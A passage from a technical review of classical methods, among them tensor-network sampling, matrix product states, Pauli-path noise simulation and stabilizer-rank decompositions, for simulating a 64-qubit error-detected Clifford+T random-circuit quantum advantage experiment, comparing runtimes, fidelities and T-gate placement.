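Qiu and colleagues reduced the memory further by updating the table in place and slicing the sum into four parts, which lowered the width to 34. The table then took 128 GiB and fitted on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They used batched sampling with 20 open output bits, so each pass returned more than a million amplitudes and yielded one sample. A pass took about 4.9 seconds on one GPU.

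| | Quantum processor | Eight H200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the revised circuit | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Lower bound on fidelity, at 95% confidence | 0.349 | 0.908 |
| XEB score | 0.390(34) | 1.009(38) |
| Run time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |

The 870 seconds is the experimenters' figure of 14.5 minutes, and their fuller accounting gives 972 seconds. The classical time includes loading the program but not waiting for the machine to become available, and Qiu and colleagues regard the two run times as equal within the uncertainty. They also produced far more samples than a fair comparison requires. Matching a fidelity of 0.349 needs only 485 samples, which would take the same eight GPUs about five minutes.

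The fidelity bound of 0.908 applies to the state whose output the classical program imitates. Before the run, Qiu and colleagues chose which 64 of the 1,389 samples to audit, and they later recomputed those samples' amplitudes at higher numerical precision. The average error was about 0.0002. With only 64 audits, the bound could not have exceeded 0.911 even for a perfect program, so the true fidelity is probably much closer to 1. The bound relies on the higher-precision amplitudes being correct, and they came from the same contraction code. However, an independent contraction of the full circuit agreed with the sampling code to within five parts in ten million.

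Scored with Renaud's probabilities, the quantum processor's own strings from the revised circuit have an XEB of 0.390(34), which agrees with the fidelity of 0.38(1) that the experimenters measured without T gates. As with the first circuit, the simulation supports the claim that the samples are accurate but refutes the claim that classical computers cannot reproduce them. None of the four people who wrote the November paper is a co-author of the experiment.

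### Why 314 T gates added so little

In the revised circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten layers, and only one is in the first 50. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the spacetime checks, which allow a T gate only where they can't detect a Z error.

Each check, when traced back from the end of the circuit, soon acts on a given qubit as X, Y or Z, more or less at random. If two checks act on the qubit with different operators, at least one of them detects a Z error, so a T gate can't go there. If all the checks acting on the qubit use the same operator, a T gate can go there only if that operator is Z, which happens about one time in three. Near the end of the circuit, many qubits have no check acting on them, so T gates can go there too. The first circuit's checks, which are public, allowed T gates at only 3–7% of places in each of the first 59 layers, but at 89% of places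 in the last layer.

Late T gates cost the classical program little because they affect few qubits. A T gate ten layers before the end can influence only qubits within about ten places of it, so its extra dot connects to a small part of the graph. Qiu and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on the width. Divide the circuit in time at any layer, and choose an order in which to go round the ring. Then

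width ≤ κ + w + 1 + γ,

where κ is the number of independent T gates before the division, w is the largest entanglement that the early Clifford gates create between the two sides of the sweep, and γ is the largest number of later CZ gates that cross between those sides. The T gates after the division don't appear in the formula. They lengthen the calculation in proportion to their number, but don't enlarge the table.

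For the revised circuit, dividing after layer 52 gives an upper limit of 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56. More careful versions of the argument reduce this to 43, and Renaud's order achieves 36. The only proven lower limit is 10, so a much better order may exist.

To check this explanation, Qiu and colleagues kept the number of T gates at 314 but moved some of them to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks. The best width found in a one-minute search rose from 39 with no moved gates to 54 with 36 early T gates, and reached the maximum of 64 with about 60. Six early T gates were enough to make the circuit too hard for their program.

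The experimenters tested the uneven placement by measuring how far the state is from any stabilizer state, which could not reveal this weakness. That distance matters for methods that break a state into stabilizer states, but it doesn't measure how little computation a program needs to process T gates that come late.

### Making the task harder again

Closing the chain into a ring defends against the sweep and adds only one CZ gate in every other layer, about 36 gates in the revised circuit, provided the chip has a suitable ring of qubits. Other defences have larger drawbacks. General two-qubit gates don't work with the present checks, and with additional layers fewer runs pass.

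Extra layers can also make the circuit easier for the method that succeeded. Qiu and colleagues generated random rings of 32, 48 and 64 qubits, with one check for every four qubits, and looked for places in the first half of each circuit where the checks allow T gates. When the circuits had half as many layers as qubits, the checks allowed T gates at every place. With 1.5 times as many layers as qubits, 59 of 60 circuits had no such place. In 64-qubit circuits with 64 layers, the checks allowed T gates at only 6% of places, but these provided about 62 independent T gates, close to the maximum of 64.

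A ring with 64 layers might therefore resist both methods better than the revised circuit does with 73. One amplitude would still take several thousand GPU-years with the ring sweep, and the early T gates would greatly increase the width of the 378-dot method. However, these circuits were only similar to the experimental ones, and nobody ran them on hardware to measure the samples' accuracy.

The experimenters have already tried adding early T gates. On 10 November, within a week of the classical samples appearing on the tracker, they posted another 64-qubit circuit with 35 T gates in its first 35 layers. The best order that Qiu and colleagues found for it has width 61, which would require a table of about 18 million terabytes, far beyond their method. The new circuit has 7 checks instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is 0.162, less than half that of the revised circuit. A rival therefore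 needs less than half as many exact samples to match the same number of strings.

The lower fidelity is consistent with the idea that checks and early T gates compete for the same places, but two circuits are too few to show a general rule. Qiu and colleagues also constructed examples in which many T gates do not lower the certified fidelity. They leave open whether an experiment can combine many early T gates with strong error detection, and whether some other classical method can simulate the successor.

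## Compressing the quantum state and exploiting noise

The program that sampled from the revised circuit computed the circuit's amplitudes almost exactly, but an approximate state with a fidelity of 0.349 would be enough. One approach compresses the state and discards its smallest parts. Another simulates the noisy process, because noise destroys much of what makes a quantum state hard to describe. The experimenters tried both approaches and judged them impractical, but they tested only small parts of the circuit.

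### A state as a chain of arrays

A matrix product state (MPS) is a chain of arrays, one for each qubit. Each array has an index for the qubit's own value, 0 or 1, and shares another index with each neighbour in the chain. To find the amplitude of a string, a program selects the matrix for each bit's value and multiplies the matrices together. The bond dimension, χ, is the number of values a shared index can take. A chain of n qubits holds about 2nχ² numbers, so 64 qubits with a bond dimension of 1,000 need 128 million numbers instead of 2⁶⁴.

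The bond dimension has to grow with entanglement. If one cuts the chain between two neighbouring qubits, the state takes the form

|ψ⟩ = Σ s_μ |L_μ⟩|R_μ⟩,

where the L_μ are perfectly distinguishable states of the left part and the R_μ are perfectly distinguishable states of the right part. The positive numbers s_μ are the singular values, and their squares add up to 1. An unentangled state has a single singular value. The entangled pair with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11 has two, and the square of each is ½. An exact MPS needs one value of the shared index for every singular value that isn't zero.

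Truncation means keeping only the χ largest singular values. The fidelity of the truncated state is the sum of the squares of the values kept. Suppose a cut has eight singular values. If each square is 1/8, keeping three values gives a fidelity of 0.375. If the squares fall off as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, keeping the largest three gives 0.875, and keeping only the largest gives 0.5.

A one-qubit gate, such as a T gate, changes one array and does not change the bond dimension. For a two-qubit gate, the program merges two neighbouring arrays, applies the gate and splits the result again. The split produces up to 2χ singular values, and the program keeps only the χ largest. Applying a two-qubit gate this way takes time proportional to χ³.

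### Random gates and Clifford gates

*What limits the simulation of quantum computers?* (Zhou, Stoudenmire and Waintal, 2020) tested truncation on chains of qubits, with layers of CZ gates separated by random rotations of every qubit. With a bond dimension of only 64, a laptop could simulate 60 qubits through 200 layers, and the error per CZ gate levelled off at about 1.2%. Larger bond dimensions brought the error down to about 1%. Below that, the computation needed grows exponentially.

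The floor follows from how the singular values fall off. If the arrays in the chain were fully random, the larger half of the singular values after a CZ gate would carry 96.2% of the total weight at any bond dimension. In the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, the larger half carried about 99%, because a single random rotation between truncations does not fully scramble the arrays.

A state made by Clifford gates alone, by contrast, is equivalent across any cut to a set of entangled pairs, each with one qubit on either side, plus some unentangled qubits. With S such pairs, the state has 2^S equal singular values, so keeping half of them keeps only 50% of the weight. Once the chain has reached its maximum bond dimension, every gate that adds another bit of entanglement across a cut therefore halves the fidelity. One such gate would leave a fidelity of 0.5 and two would leave 0.25, so a classical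 simulation aiming for 0.349 could tolerate only one.

The task would still be hard if the gates were random. At an error of 1% per gate, the fidelity drops to 0.35 after about 105 gates, which is little more than three layers of the ring. Over all 2,336 CZ gates between data qubits, it would drop to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. The experiment's high fidelity therefore makes truncation hard by itself, and the equal singular values make it harder.

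Truncation has done better against experiments with low fidelity. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 54-qubit grid modelled on Google's 2019 experiment and matched the experiment's fidelity of 0.002 in less than 48 hours on a single processor core. Their simulated circuits used CZ gates, which create less entanglement than Google's gates. With a gate close to Google's, the error per gate rose to about 5%, too high to match the experiment.

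### What a fidelity of 0.35 would take

For a state with 2^S equal singular values across a cut, keeping χ of them gives a fidelity of at most

F ≤ χ / 2^S.

Here S is also the entanglement entropy in bits. Taking S = 27, the lowest value in the experimenters' random search, a fidelity of 0.35 requires

χ ≥ 0.35 × 2²⁷ ≈ 47 million.

An array in the middle of the chain has 2χ² entries, about 4.4 × 10¹⁵. At eight bytes per entry, just one of the chain's 64 arrays would need roughly 35,000 terabytes, several times the memory of a leading supercomputer. A single gate at this bond dimension would take about 10²³ operations, which eight GPUs would need about 300 years to complete at the speed of the run on the first circuit.

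These figures are optimistic for the rival. The value of 27 is for one unusually good division of the qubits, but a chain needs low entanglement at every cut along its length. At a cut with the maximum of 32 bits, the array would take 1,024 times as much memory. The formula also covers only one truncation of the finished state. A real simulation truncates repeatedly, and Zhou and colleagues found that the losses multiply.

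The T gates, however, make the state easier to compress. The bound is exact only for a circuit without them, because they make the singular values unequal and truncation less damaging. A completely random state gives an idea of how much this could help. Its singular values follow a known distribution, in which the largest 11% carry 35% of the weight. Across a cut with 2²⁷ singular values, that would reduce the bond dimension about threefold and the memory about ninefold, to nearly 4,000 terabytes per array. A large supercomputer could hold one such array but not a full chain of them.

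This helps little with the revised circuit, because only one of its 314 T gates comes in the first 50 layers. Its singular values are equal or nearly equal for most of the run, and an MPS simulation has to get through those layers first. The late placement of the T gates let Qiu and colleagues simulate the circuit, but it makes ordinary truncation harder.

Error detection also greatly increases the memory needed, because it raises the fidelity and the memory grows with the square of the fidelity. Without checks, the measured fidelity was 0.0029. At that fidelity, the same formula with S = 27 gives a bond dimension of about 390,000 and 2.4 terabytes per array, which a modest cluster could hold.

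### The test on an H100

Martiel and colleagues ran an MPS program on one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. For each maximum bond dimension, they recorded how many layers the program could simulate before its fidelity fell below 0.38, the measured fidelity of the circuit without T gates. They repeated the test on a ring of the same width with fully random one-qubit gates between the CZ layers and found the revised circuit significantly harder to compress.

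They also measured how the simulation time grows with the number of layers, x, and fitted the curve 2^(1.36x − 0.94) to it. Each additional layer multiplies the time by about 2.6, and ten more multiply it by about 12,000.

The measurements behind this curve can cover only the early part of the circuit. An 80 GB GPU can hold 64 full-size arrays up to a bond dimension χ of about 8,000, or 2¹³. If the time grows as χ³, the fitted curve implies that χ reaches this limit after roughly 30 layers, when the program has processed at most one T gate. The test therefore shows how badly an MPS handles the Clifford part of the circuit, but gives almost no information about the effect of the T gates.

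For that, the experimenters compared the singular values of four small circuits. Three had 14 qubits: one with fully random gates, a Clifford circuit, and the same Clifford circuit with T gates placed at random in 7% of the possible places, the same share as in the experiment. The fourth resembled the experimental circuit but was an open chain with only 14 layers. In the Clifford circuit, the fidelity fell in direct proportion to the number of singular values removed. With the T gates added, it fell more slowly, but still much faster than with fully random gates. The singular values of the circuit that resembled the experiment were closer to equal than those of the circuit with randomly placed T gates.

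The claim that truncation fails for the whole revised circuit is based on these small cases and an extrapolation from the early layers. The extrapolation is fairly reliable for the first 50 layers, since a near-Clifford state has a nearly flat spectrum at any size. It is less reliable for circuits with many early T gates, such as the experimenters' November successor. That circuit's lower certified fidelity would also more than halve the bond dimension a classical simulation needs under the same bound.

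### How noise removes contributions

Other methods simulate the noisy state instead of the ideal one. *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (Aharonov, Gao and colleagues, 2022) expresses each output probability as a sum over Pauli paths. Each path assigns every qubit either a Pauli operator or no operator after each layer of gates, and the gates determine how much the path contributes to the sum. There are so many paths that adding them all up is no easier than simulating the ideal circuit.

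Noise shrinks most of these contributions. In the simplest model, random errors multiply a path's contribution by 1 − γ at every place where the path has an X, Y or Z, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The number of such places, w, is the path's weight, so noise multiplies its contribution by (1 − γ)^w in total. At γ = 1%, a path of weight 100 keeps about 37% of its contribution, and one of weight 1,000 keeps 0.004%. The algorithm computes the paths up to a maximum weight and drops the rest.

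Aharonov and colleagues proved that the light paths of a random circuit can be listed in time that grows exponentially with the maximum weight. For a given accuracy, that weight must grow as 1/γ, so cutting the error rate γ to a tenth makes the maximum weight ten times as large and raises the running time to roughly its tenth power. For a fixed error rate, the time grows only as a power of the number of qubits, so computer scientists call the algorithm efficient, even though the power can be so high that nobody could run it.

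By a rough calculation, noise at γ = 0.04% shrinks a path to 1% of its original size only if the path has a weight of about 11,500 or more. The revised circuit has only 64 × 74 = 4,736 places, counting the start and every layer, so no path is heavy enough to drop.

The fidelity supports the same conclusion. In a random circuit, a typical path has an X, Y or Z on at least one qubit at 15 of every 16 two-qubit gates. If each gate has a random error with probability p, the errors multiply the path's contribution by 1 − 16p/15 at each of those gates. Over N gates, the total factor is about (1 − p)^N, the probability of a run without errors. A typical path therefore keeps roughly 38% of its contribution at a fidelity of 0.38, compared with about 0.2% at the 0.2% fidelity of Google's 2019 experiment.

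*A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* (Schuster, Yin and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantees to noisy circuits that are not random. Its algorithm estimates average measurement results, which is easier than drawing samples. According to *Pauli path simulations of noisy quantum circuits beyond average case* (2024), sampling also requires the output probabilities to be spread over many strings. The revised circuit probably meets this condition, since the experimenters found well-spread outputs with far fewer T gates. The low error rate is therefore the main obstacle.

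### The error rate a rival has to match

If every gate fails independently with probability ε and any failure ruins the run, a fidelity of 0.38 over about 2,500 gates means

ε = 1 − 0.38^(1/2500) ≈ 0.00039,

or about 0.04% per gate. Martiel and colleagues use this value in their supplement when they discuss noise-based simulation, but do not reconcile it with the 0.02% per CZ gate in their main text.

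The figures probably differ because they include different errors. The calculation above attributes the entire loss of fidelity to CZ gates, including the loss from readout and waiting. The experimenters' noise simulations model those errors separately, so their 0.02% probably describes the CZ gates alone. Readout accounts for most of the gap, since the same formula gives 0.024% with the readout-corrected fidelity of 0.55.

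For a rival, 0.04% is the more useful figure, because readout errors also affect the published strings.

| Case | Error per two-qubit gate |
|---|---|
| Lowest rate simulated by Noh and colleagues, described below | 6% |
| Floor for truncated chains with random rotations | about 1% |
| Revised circuit without checks, from its fidelity of 0.0029 | 0.25% |
| Average physical CZ gate on the data qubits | 0.18% |
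| Revised circuit with checks, all errors counted | 0.04% |
| Revised circuit with checks, CZ gates alone | 0.02% |

### Simulating the noisy state directly

*Efficient classical simulation of noisy random quantum circuits in one dimension* (Noh, Jiang and Fefferman, 2020) stores the noisy state as a matrix product operator (MPO), the counterpart of an MPS for a mixture of states. The qubit index of each array takes four values instead of two.

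The bond dimension of an MPO first grows, as gates create correlations, and later shrinks, as noise destroys them. After enough layers, the state is completely random, and a bond dimension of 1 describes it. The hardest moment is in between. Noh and colleagues simulated chains of up to 18 qubits with fully random two-qubit gates, plus one set of 32 qubits at an error rate of 10%, and measured an entropy that indicates the bond dimension needed:

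| Error per gate | Hardest depth (layers) | Peak entropy (bits) | Bond dimension used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 2.75 | 80 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 150 |
| 6% | 9–10 | 6.3 | 400 |

The peak stopped rising once the chain had about 8 to 12 qubits. Beyond that size, extra qubits no longer made the simulation exponentially harder. A larger one-dimensional processor with the same error rate would therefore gain little advantage over this method.

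But the peak entropy rises as the error rate falls, and the bond dimension grows exponentially with that entropy. Noh and colleagues fit the peak entropy as 0.5 × p^(−0.9), where p is the error rate. They could not simulate error rates below 6% because the computations took too long. At p = 0.04%, their fit gives about 570 bits. They also argue that the entropy may grow only as 1/√p at low error rates, which gives about 77 bits when scaled from the result at 6%. Both values exceed 64 bits, the maximum for a cut through the middle of a 64-qubit chain. If either formula holds, noise does not noticeably limit the size of the MPO before the circuit ends. But both estimates extrapolate to an error rate 150 times lower than the lowest one simulated, and Noh and colleagues warn that their data cover too narrow a range to determine the exponent reliably.

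*Simulating Noisy Quantum Circuits with Matrix Product Density Operators* (2020) used a related format and similarly found that a small bond dimension was enough to simulate one-dimensional random circuits when the noise was strong.

Martiel and colleagues tried the MPO method on the revised circuit with the bond dimension capped at 256. The bond dimension reached the cap after four of the 73 layers, with an entropy of 8 bits, the maximum for a bond dimension of 256. It could not have reached the cap sooner, because when a ring is laid out as a chain, four CZ gates cross a typical cut in four layers, and each can multiply the bond dimension by at most four, giving 4⁴ = 256.

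The result is weak evidence about the whole circuit because correlations always grow at first. In the 2020 simulations, they grew for nine or ten layers even at an error rate of 6%. The cap was also lower than the 400 that Noh and colleagues had used six years earlier. The case against the method rests mainly on the error rate and the scaling argument. Manabe and colleagues also expected noise-based methods to be impractical for the first circuit, but they relied on the experimenters' estimate and did not test this themselves.

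The hardware was outside the range of the published MPO simulations even before error detection. Without error detection, the revised circuit would have had an effective error of 0.25% per gate, 24 times lower than the lowest rate in the 2020 study. Error detection reduced the effective error by another factor of about six.

*Noise-induced suppression of MPO truncation errors in noisy random circuits* (2026) examines another way noise can help, by damping the errors that truncation introduces. The experimenters tested the 2020 method, so their result does not rule out an improved version. Any such version would still have to work at an error rate of about 0.04%, which leaves much of the ideal signal intact.

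## Exploiting the small number of T gates

The revised circuit has 314 T gates and about 7,000 Clifford gates, and a classical computer can simulate the Clifford gates with almost no effort. Several simulation methods rely on this. Entanglement slows them only a little, and they don't need noise, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of T gates. Extrapolating to 314 T gates gives running times of billions of years or more. The program that sampled from the revised circuit also treats the T gates specially, but its running time depends mainly on where they are, not on how many there are.

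### One T gate, then two

A T gate is a weighted sum of doing nothing and applying a Z, with weights cos(π/8) and −i · sin(π/8). Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and passes through a Hadamard gate, a T gate and another Hadamard gate. This circuit is a weighted sum of two Clifford circuits, which are easy to simulate. The first has nothing in place of the T gate, so the two Hadamard gates cancel and the output is 0. The second has a Z in its place, which the Hadamard gates turn into an X, so the output is 1. The original circuit therefore outputs 0 with probability cos²(π/8), about 85.4%, and 1 otherwise.

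With two T gates this expansion has four terms, and with 314 it has 2³¹⁴, or about 10⁹⁴. Treating the T gates together reduces the number. As *New techniques for bounding stabilizer rank* (2021) explains, Clifford operations can perform a T gate if they are supplied with an extra qubit in the state

|T⟩ = (|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2.

A circuit with t T gates is equivalent to a Clifford computation that uses up t copies of the state |T⟩. A program can write those copies as a sum of stabilizer states, simulate each term separately, and add up the results. The stabilizer rank is the smallest possible number of terms in that sum.

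Two copies of |T⟩ have four amplitudes, which one can group as follows:

|T⟩|T⟩ = ½(|00⟩ + i|11⟩) + ½e^(iπ/4)(|01⟩ + |10⟩).

Each bracket is a stabilizer state up to normalization, so two copies need two terms instead of four. Grouping 314 T gates in pairs gives 2¹⁵⁷ terms. In general, decomposing k copies into r terms gives about 2^(αt) terms for t T gates, where α = log₂(r)/k.

### How far the exponent has fallen

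In 2016, Bravyi and Gosset wrote six copies of the magic state as a sum of seven stabilizer states. Kocia (2020), in *Improved Strong Simulation of Universal Quantum Circuits*, wrote twelve copies with 47 terms. The current record comes from Qassim, Pashayan and Gosset (2021), in *Improved upper bounds on the stabilizer rank of magic states*, who linked small entangled states into chains. In a long chain, every four additional T gates triple the number of terms.

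| Decomposition | α | Terms for 314 T gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy into 2 terms | 1 | 2³¹⁴ |
| 2 copies into 2 terms | 0.5 | 2¹⁵⁷ |
| 6 copies into 7 terms | 0.468 | 2¹⁴⁷ |
| 12 copies into 47 terms | 0.463 | 2¹⁴⁵ |
| 6 copies into 6 terms | 0.431 | 2¹³⁵ |
| Long chains | 0.396 | 2¹²⁴ |

Two results from October 2026 do not change the last row, although they look like improvements. Bevins (2026), in *A three-eighths upper bound on the stabilizer-rank exponent...*, used AI systems to find a decomposition with α = 0.375, but for a different non-stabilizer state from the one a T gate uses. Bevins also calls this state T. Labib and Russo (2026), in *Stabilizer rank bounds for magic-state orbits*, explain that under one common convention the T gate's state is called "H-type" and the other state "T-type". The two states already differ at four copies, which need exactly four terms for the T gate's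 state and three for the other.

The second result does concern the right state. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent wrote seven copies of it with ten terms, down from the previous best of twelve. This also gives 60 terms for 13 copies. The corresponding exponents are 0.475 and 0.454, so the discovery helps with small groups of T gates, but the chains need fewer terms for large ones. According to *Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals* (Koch, 2026), the best exponent was still 0.396 in November.

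### Where 0.228 comes from

All these decompositions are exact. A rival who has to reach a fidelity of only 0.349 can make do with fewer terms, and the number depends on how large the coefficients are. The relevant quantity is the stabilizer extent, the smallest possible value of

(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)²

over all ways of writing a state as a sum of stabilizer states with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. For one copy of |T⟩, the best choice has two coefficients of size 0.541, so the extent is about 1.172, which is 1/cos²(π/8). The extents of separate copies multiply. For t copies the extent is therefore 1.172^t, or 2^(0.228t).

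*Simulation of quantum circuits by low-rank stabilizer decompositions* (Bravyi, Browne and colleagues, 2018) describes how to approximate the state by drawing terms at random, with larger coefficients more likely, and keeping only those drawn. Coming within a distance δ of the state takes at most 1 + extent/δ² terms. A fidelity of 0.349 allows δ² = 0.651, which gives about 6 × 10²¹ terms for 314 T gates.

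Approximate simulation can thus already achieve an exponent of 0.228. Martiel and colleagues cite a conjecture that no approximate decomposition can do better, but the proved lower limit on the number of terms is far smaller, at a constant times t²/log t. This limit was already known for T gates, and Sinha and Lovitz (2026) extended it to every one-qubit non-stabilizer state in *Improved bounds on stabilizer extent and Clifford rank*. For 314 T gates, t²/log₂ t is only about 12,000, and the constant is unknown.

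The gap is so wide because a state with a huge extent might still be a sum of a few stabilizer states, if those terms have large coefficients and nearly cancel one another. Sinha and Lovitz showed that a sum of k terms has an extent of at most 2^(c√(k log k)) for some constant c, which limits the cancellation but still allows a great deal of it. According to *A note on tomography of states with low stabilizer rank* (2026), an exponential lower limit would follow if the extent could never exceed a fixed power of the number of terms, but nobody has proved such a bound.

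Even if true, the conjecture would establish little about the revised circuit. It concerns 314 copies of |T⟩, which occupy 314 qubits, while the circuit's output occupies 64. Every string of 64 bits is a stabilizer state, so 2⁶⁴ terms are always enough for the output. The exact decomposition exceeds 2⁶⁴ terms at about 162 T gates, and the approximate one at about 280. With 314 T gates, both are longer than a plain list of the amplitudes. Their remaining advantage is that they need less memory, because a program can process the terms one at a time.

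### The test with QuiZX

Martiel and colleagues compared several programs of this kind on the revised circuit and found QuiZX the fastest by far. It builds on *Classical simulation of quantum circuits with partial and graphical stabiliser decompositions* (Kissinger, van de Wetering and Vilmart, 2022), which represents a circuit as a diagram. The program expands a few T gates at a time, simplifies the diagram for each resulting term, and repeats. The simplification can remove further T gates. When certain entangled states appear in the diagram, the program can use a special decomposition with an exponent of about 0.25.

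The experimenters timed QuiZX on versions of the circuit with up to 70 T gates and fitted the curve

time = 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ × 2^(0.327t).

The simplifications lower the exponent below 0.396. The fit's prefactor has no stated unit. If the unit is seconds, a circuit with 75 T gates should take about 500 seconds, but in the validation run with 75 T gates, the same program took an average of 54,041 seconds per sample, about 108 times as long. If the unit is minutes, the fit gives 30,000 seconds, which is closer. The two tests may also have differed in where the T gates were placed or which computers were used.

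The extrapolation to 314 T gates therefore has two possible starting points:

| Starting point | α = 0.327 | α = 0.228 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve, read in seconds | 5 × 10¹⁸ years | 2 × 10⁹ years |
| 54,041 seconds at 75 T gates | 6 × 10²⁰ years | 4 × 10¹³ years |

The right-hand column is hypothetical because it combines QuiZX's speed with an exponent that QuiZX did not achieve. The left-hand column extrapolates a curve measured up to 70 T gates by another 244 T gates, which multiplies the running time by about 10²⁴.

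Qiu and colleagues' program sampled from the circuit in minutes with all 314 T gates in place, so none of these figures measures how hard the circuit is to simulate. T gates late in the circuit add little to that program's running time, but in QuiZX's fitted curve each additional T gate multiplies the time by 1.25, regardless of its position.

### Drawing a sample instead of computing an amplitude

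The times above are for computing one output probability. To sample with a stabilizer decomposition, a program can choose the bits one by one, but this requires the probabilities of partial strings. Computing each of these is like computing an amplitude of a circuit with twice as many T gates, which doubles the exponent of the running time.

Koch avoids this by starting from a circuit in which a measurement replaces every T gate. That circuit is Clifford, so sampling a bit string from it takes little computation. The program then puts the T gates back one at a time. For each one, it computes two probabilities and uses them to decide whether to keep the current string or flip a fixed set of its bits.

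In the one-qubit example, replacing the T gate with a measurement makes the output a fair coin flip. After putting the T gate back, the program computes the probabilities of 0 and 1, which are 85.4% and 14.6%. It changes a 1 to a 0 with probability 85.4%, and a 0 to a 1 with probability 14.6%. The result is 0 with probability

½ × 0.854 + ½ × 0.854 = 0.854,

as it should be.

For the revised circuit, Koch's method computes 2 × 314 = 628 probabilities per sample. An older method, which updates the sample after each gate that can change it, would need more than 9,000. Most of the 628 probabilities are for circuits with far fewer than 314 T gates, so at α = 0.396 computing all of them takes only about eight times as long as computing one amplitude of the full circuit. Rejection sampling needs about ten such amplitudes per sample, so Koch's method saves little time for this experiment. However,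 its samples are exact, while those from rejection sampling with a cutoff are not quite exact. Koch developed the method for error-correction circuits, which have many Clifford gates and few T gates.

### Hiding T gates in a Clifford circuit

Hybrid methods store the state as a Clifford circuit C applied to a simpler state |φ⟩. In *Classical simulability of Clifford+T circuits with Clifford-augmented matrix product states*, Liu and Clark (2024) store |φ⟩ as a matrix product state, which is a compressed chain of arrays. A matrix product state fails on the revised circuit when used alone. In the hybrid method, a new Clifford gate changes only C, so the chain doesn't have to represent the entanglement that Clifford gates create.

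A T gate on a qubit has to act on |φ⟩. Seen from behind C, its Z becomes some Pauli operator P, usually spread over many qubits, and the T gate becomes

cos(π/8) · I − i · sin(π/8) · P.

If one qubit of |φ⟩ is still 0 and P acts on it as X or Y, the program can choose an additional Clifford operation that confines the rotation to this qubit and absorb the rest into C. The chain stays unentangled, but the qubit is no longer 0 and can't be used this way again. This method can therefore handle at most 64 T gates in a 64-qubit circuit.

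Martiel and colleagues checked how many of the 314 T gates add almost no computation to the simulation. They traced each T gate's Z operator back to the start of the circuit and recorded the qubits on which it became X or Y. This gave a table with 64 rows and 314 columns. The table has 64 independent columns, the maximum possible, so 64 T gates add almost no computation and the other 250 create entanglement.

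Their test run agreed with this. The first 64 T gates needed a bond dimension of only 1, and after that the bond dimension required for a fidelity of 0.38 grew as 2^(0.19t). The running time grows as the cube of the bond dimension, so it grows as 2^(0.57t). It rises faster than QuiZX's, but the rise starts later and from a lower level.

The growth can't continue through all 250 remaining T gates, because a 64-qubit chain never needs a bond dimension above 2³². At the fitted rate, the bond dimension would reach that limit after about 168 of those gates. The largest array would then have twice as many entries as the full quantum state, and each gate would take far more work than updating the state directly. Most of the curve before that point is also an extrapolation. A bond dimension of about 8,000, the most that one 80 GB GPU can hold for such a chain, would be enough for only about 68 T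 gates beyond the first 64.

The positions of the T gates matter here too, because only 36 of the 314 come before the last ten layers. If the program processes the T gates in time order, |φ⟩ stays unentangled through the first 63 of the 73 layers, and all the difficulty comes in the last ten.

Clifft, a simulator by Chase and Labib (2026), stores the non-Clifford part as a list of amplitudes instead of a chain. It adjusts the size of the list during the run, and each T gate can at most double it, so Clifft would not have to allocate 2⁶⁴ numbers from the beginning, contrary to an objection by Martiel and colleagues. After 63 layers the list would have at most 2³⁶ entries, or 512 GiB at eight bytes each. It would reach the full 2⁶⁴ entries only in the last ten layers, but that is still too many for the method to work.

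Both hybrids perform poorly on late T gates because C has spread each one over most of the register. Qiu and colleagues' method instead keeps each one connected only to nearby qubits.

### What the stabilizer entropy measures

To test whether the late placement of the T gates weakens the circuit, the experimenters measured how far the output state is from any stabilizer state. They used the stabilizer entropy of order 2,

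M₂ = −log₂( Σ ⟨P⟩⁴ / 2ⁿ ),

where the sum runs over all 4ⁿ Pauli operators on n qubits and ⟨P⟩ is the average result of measuring P. For a stabilizer state, 2ⁿ of these averages are +1 or −1 and the others are 0, so M₂ is 0. For |T⟩, the averages are 1 for "do nothing", 1/√2 for X and for Y, and 0 for Z. The fourth powers add up to 1.5, and M₂ is 0.415.

In the trials with 20 qubits, 20 layers and 100 T gates, the lowest M₂ with restricted placement was 17.66 and the highest with free placement was 18.00. Martiel and colleagues concluded that the circuits should still be hard to simulate with stabilizer decompositions.

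The small difference is only limited reassurance, because M₂ is close to its maximum. A random state of n qubits has an M₂ of about n − 2, which is 18 for 20 qubits. A hundred separate copies of |T⟩ would total 41.5, more than twice the most that 20 qubits can have. With so many T gates, even a poor arrangement of them can give an M₂ close to 18.

M₂ also describes only the final state, so it can't be used to detect that a circuit is easy to simulate classically until its last few layers. The trial circuits may have had a milder form of the problem, because they were as deep as they were wide, and Qiu and colleagues found that random circuits of that shape usually keep many independent places for early T gates.

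### Replacing T gates with Clifford gates

A rival could also replace a few T gates with S gates, the closest Clifford gates, if the fidelity allows it. Each replacement multiplies the fidelity by cos²(π/8) = 0.8536.

To test this, the experimenters cut pieces 12 and 14 qubits wide from the middle of the circuit and replaced up to 40 randomly chosen T gates in each. The fidelity fell exponentially with the number of replacements, at the same rate for both widths. Their limit of five replacements is slightly strict, since simple multiplication gives a fidelity of 0.387 after six, still above the measured 0.38.

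Replacing T gates in groups lowers the fidelity less per gate than replacing them one at a time. The three-qubit CCZ gate, which can be built with seven T gates, flips the sign of one bit string out of eight. Leaving it out gives a fidelity of (6/8)² = 0.5625, or about 0.92 for each T gate removed. The experimenters base their higher limit of 12 replacements on this figure, but they do not show that the circuit contains suitable groups of T gates, so 12 is optimistic for the classical rival.

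Even the permitted replacements gain very little, because a rival can spend the same fidelity on random strings. Replacing a T gate with an S gate multiplies the fidelity by 0.8536, or 2^(−0.228), and the running time by 2^(−α). Filling the set with random strings until the fidelity has fallen by the same factor also multiplies the work by 2^(−0.228). The net saving per T gate is therefore

2^(α − 0.228),

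which is about 7% for QuiZX's exponent of 0.327. Five replacements make the simulation 1.4 times faster than random strings alone would. At α = 0.228, the saving disappears entirely.

### Expanding only the early T gates

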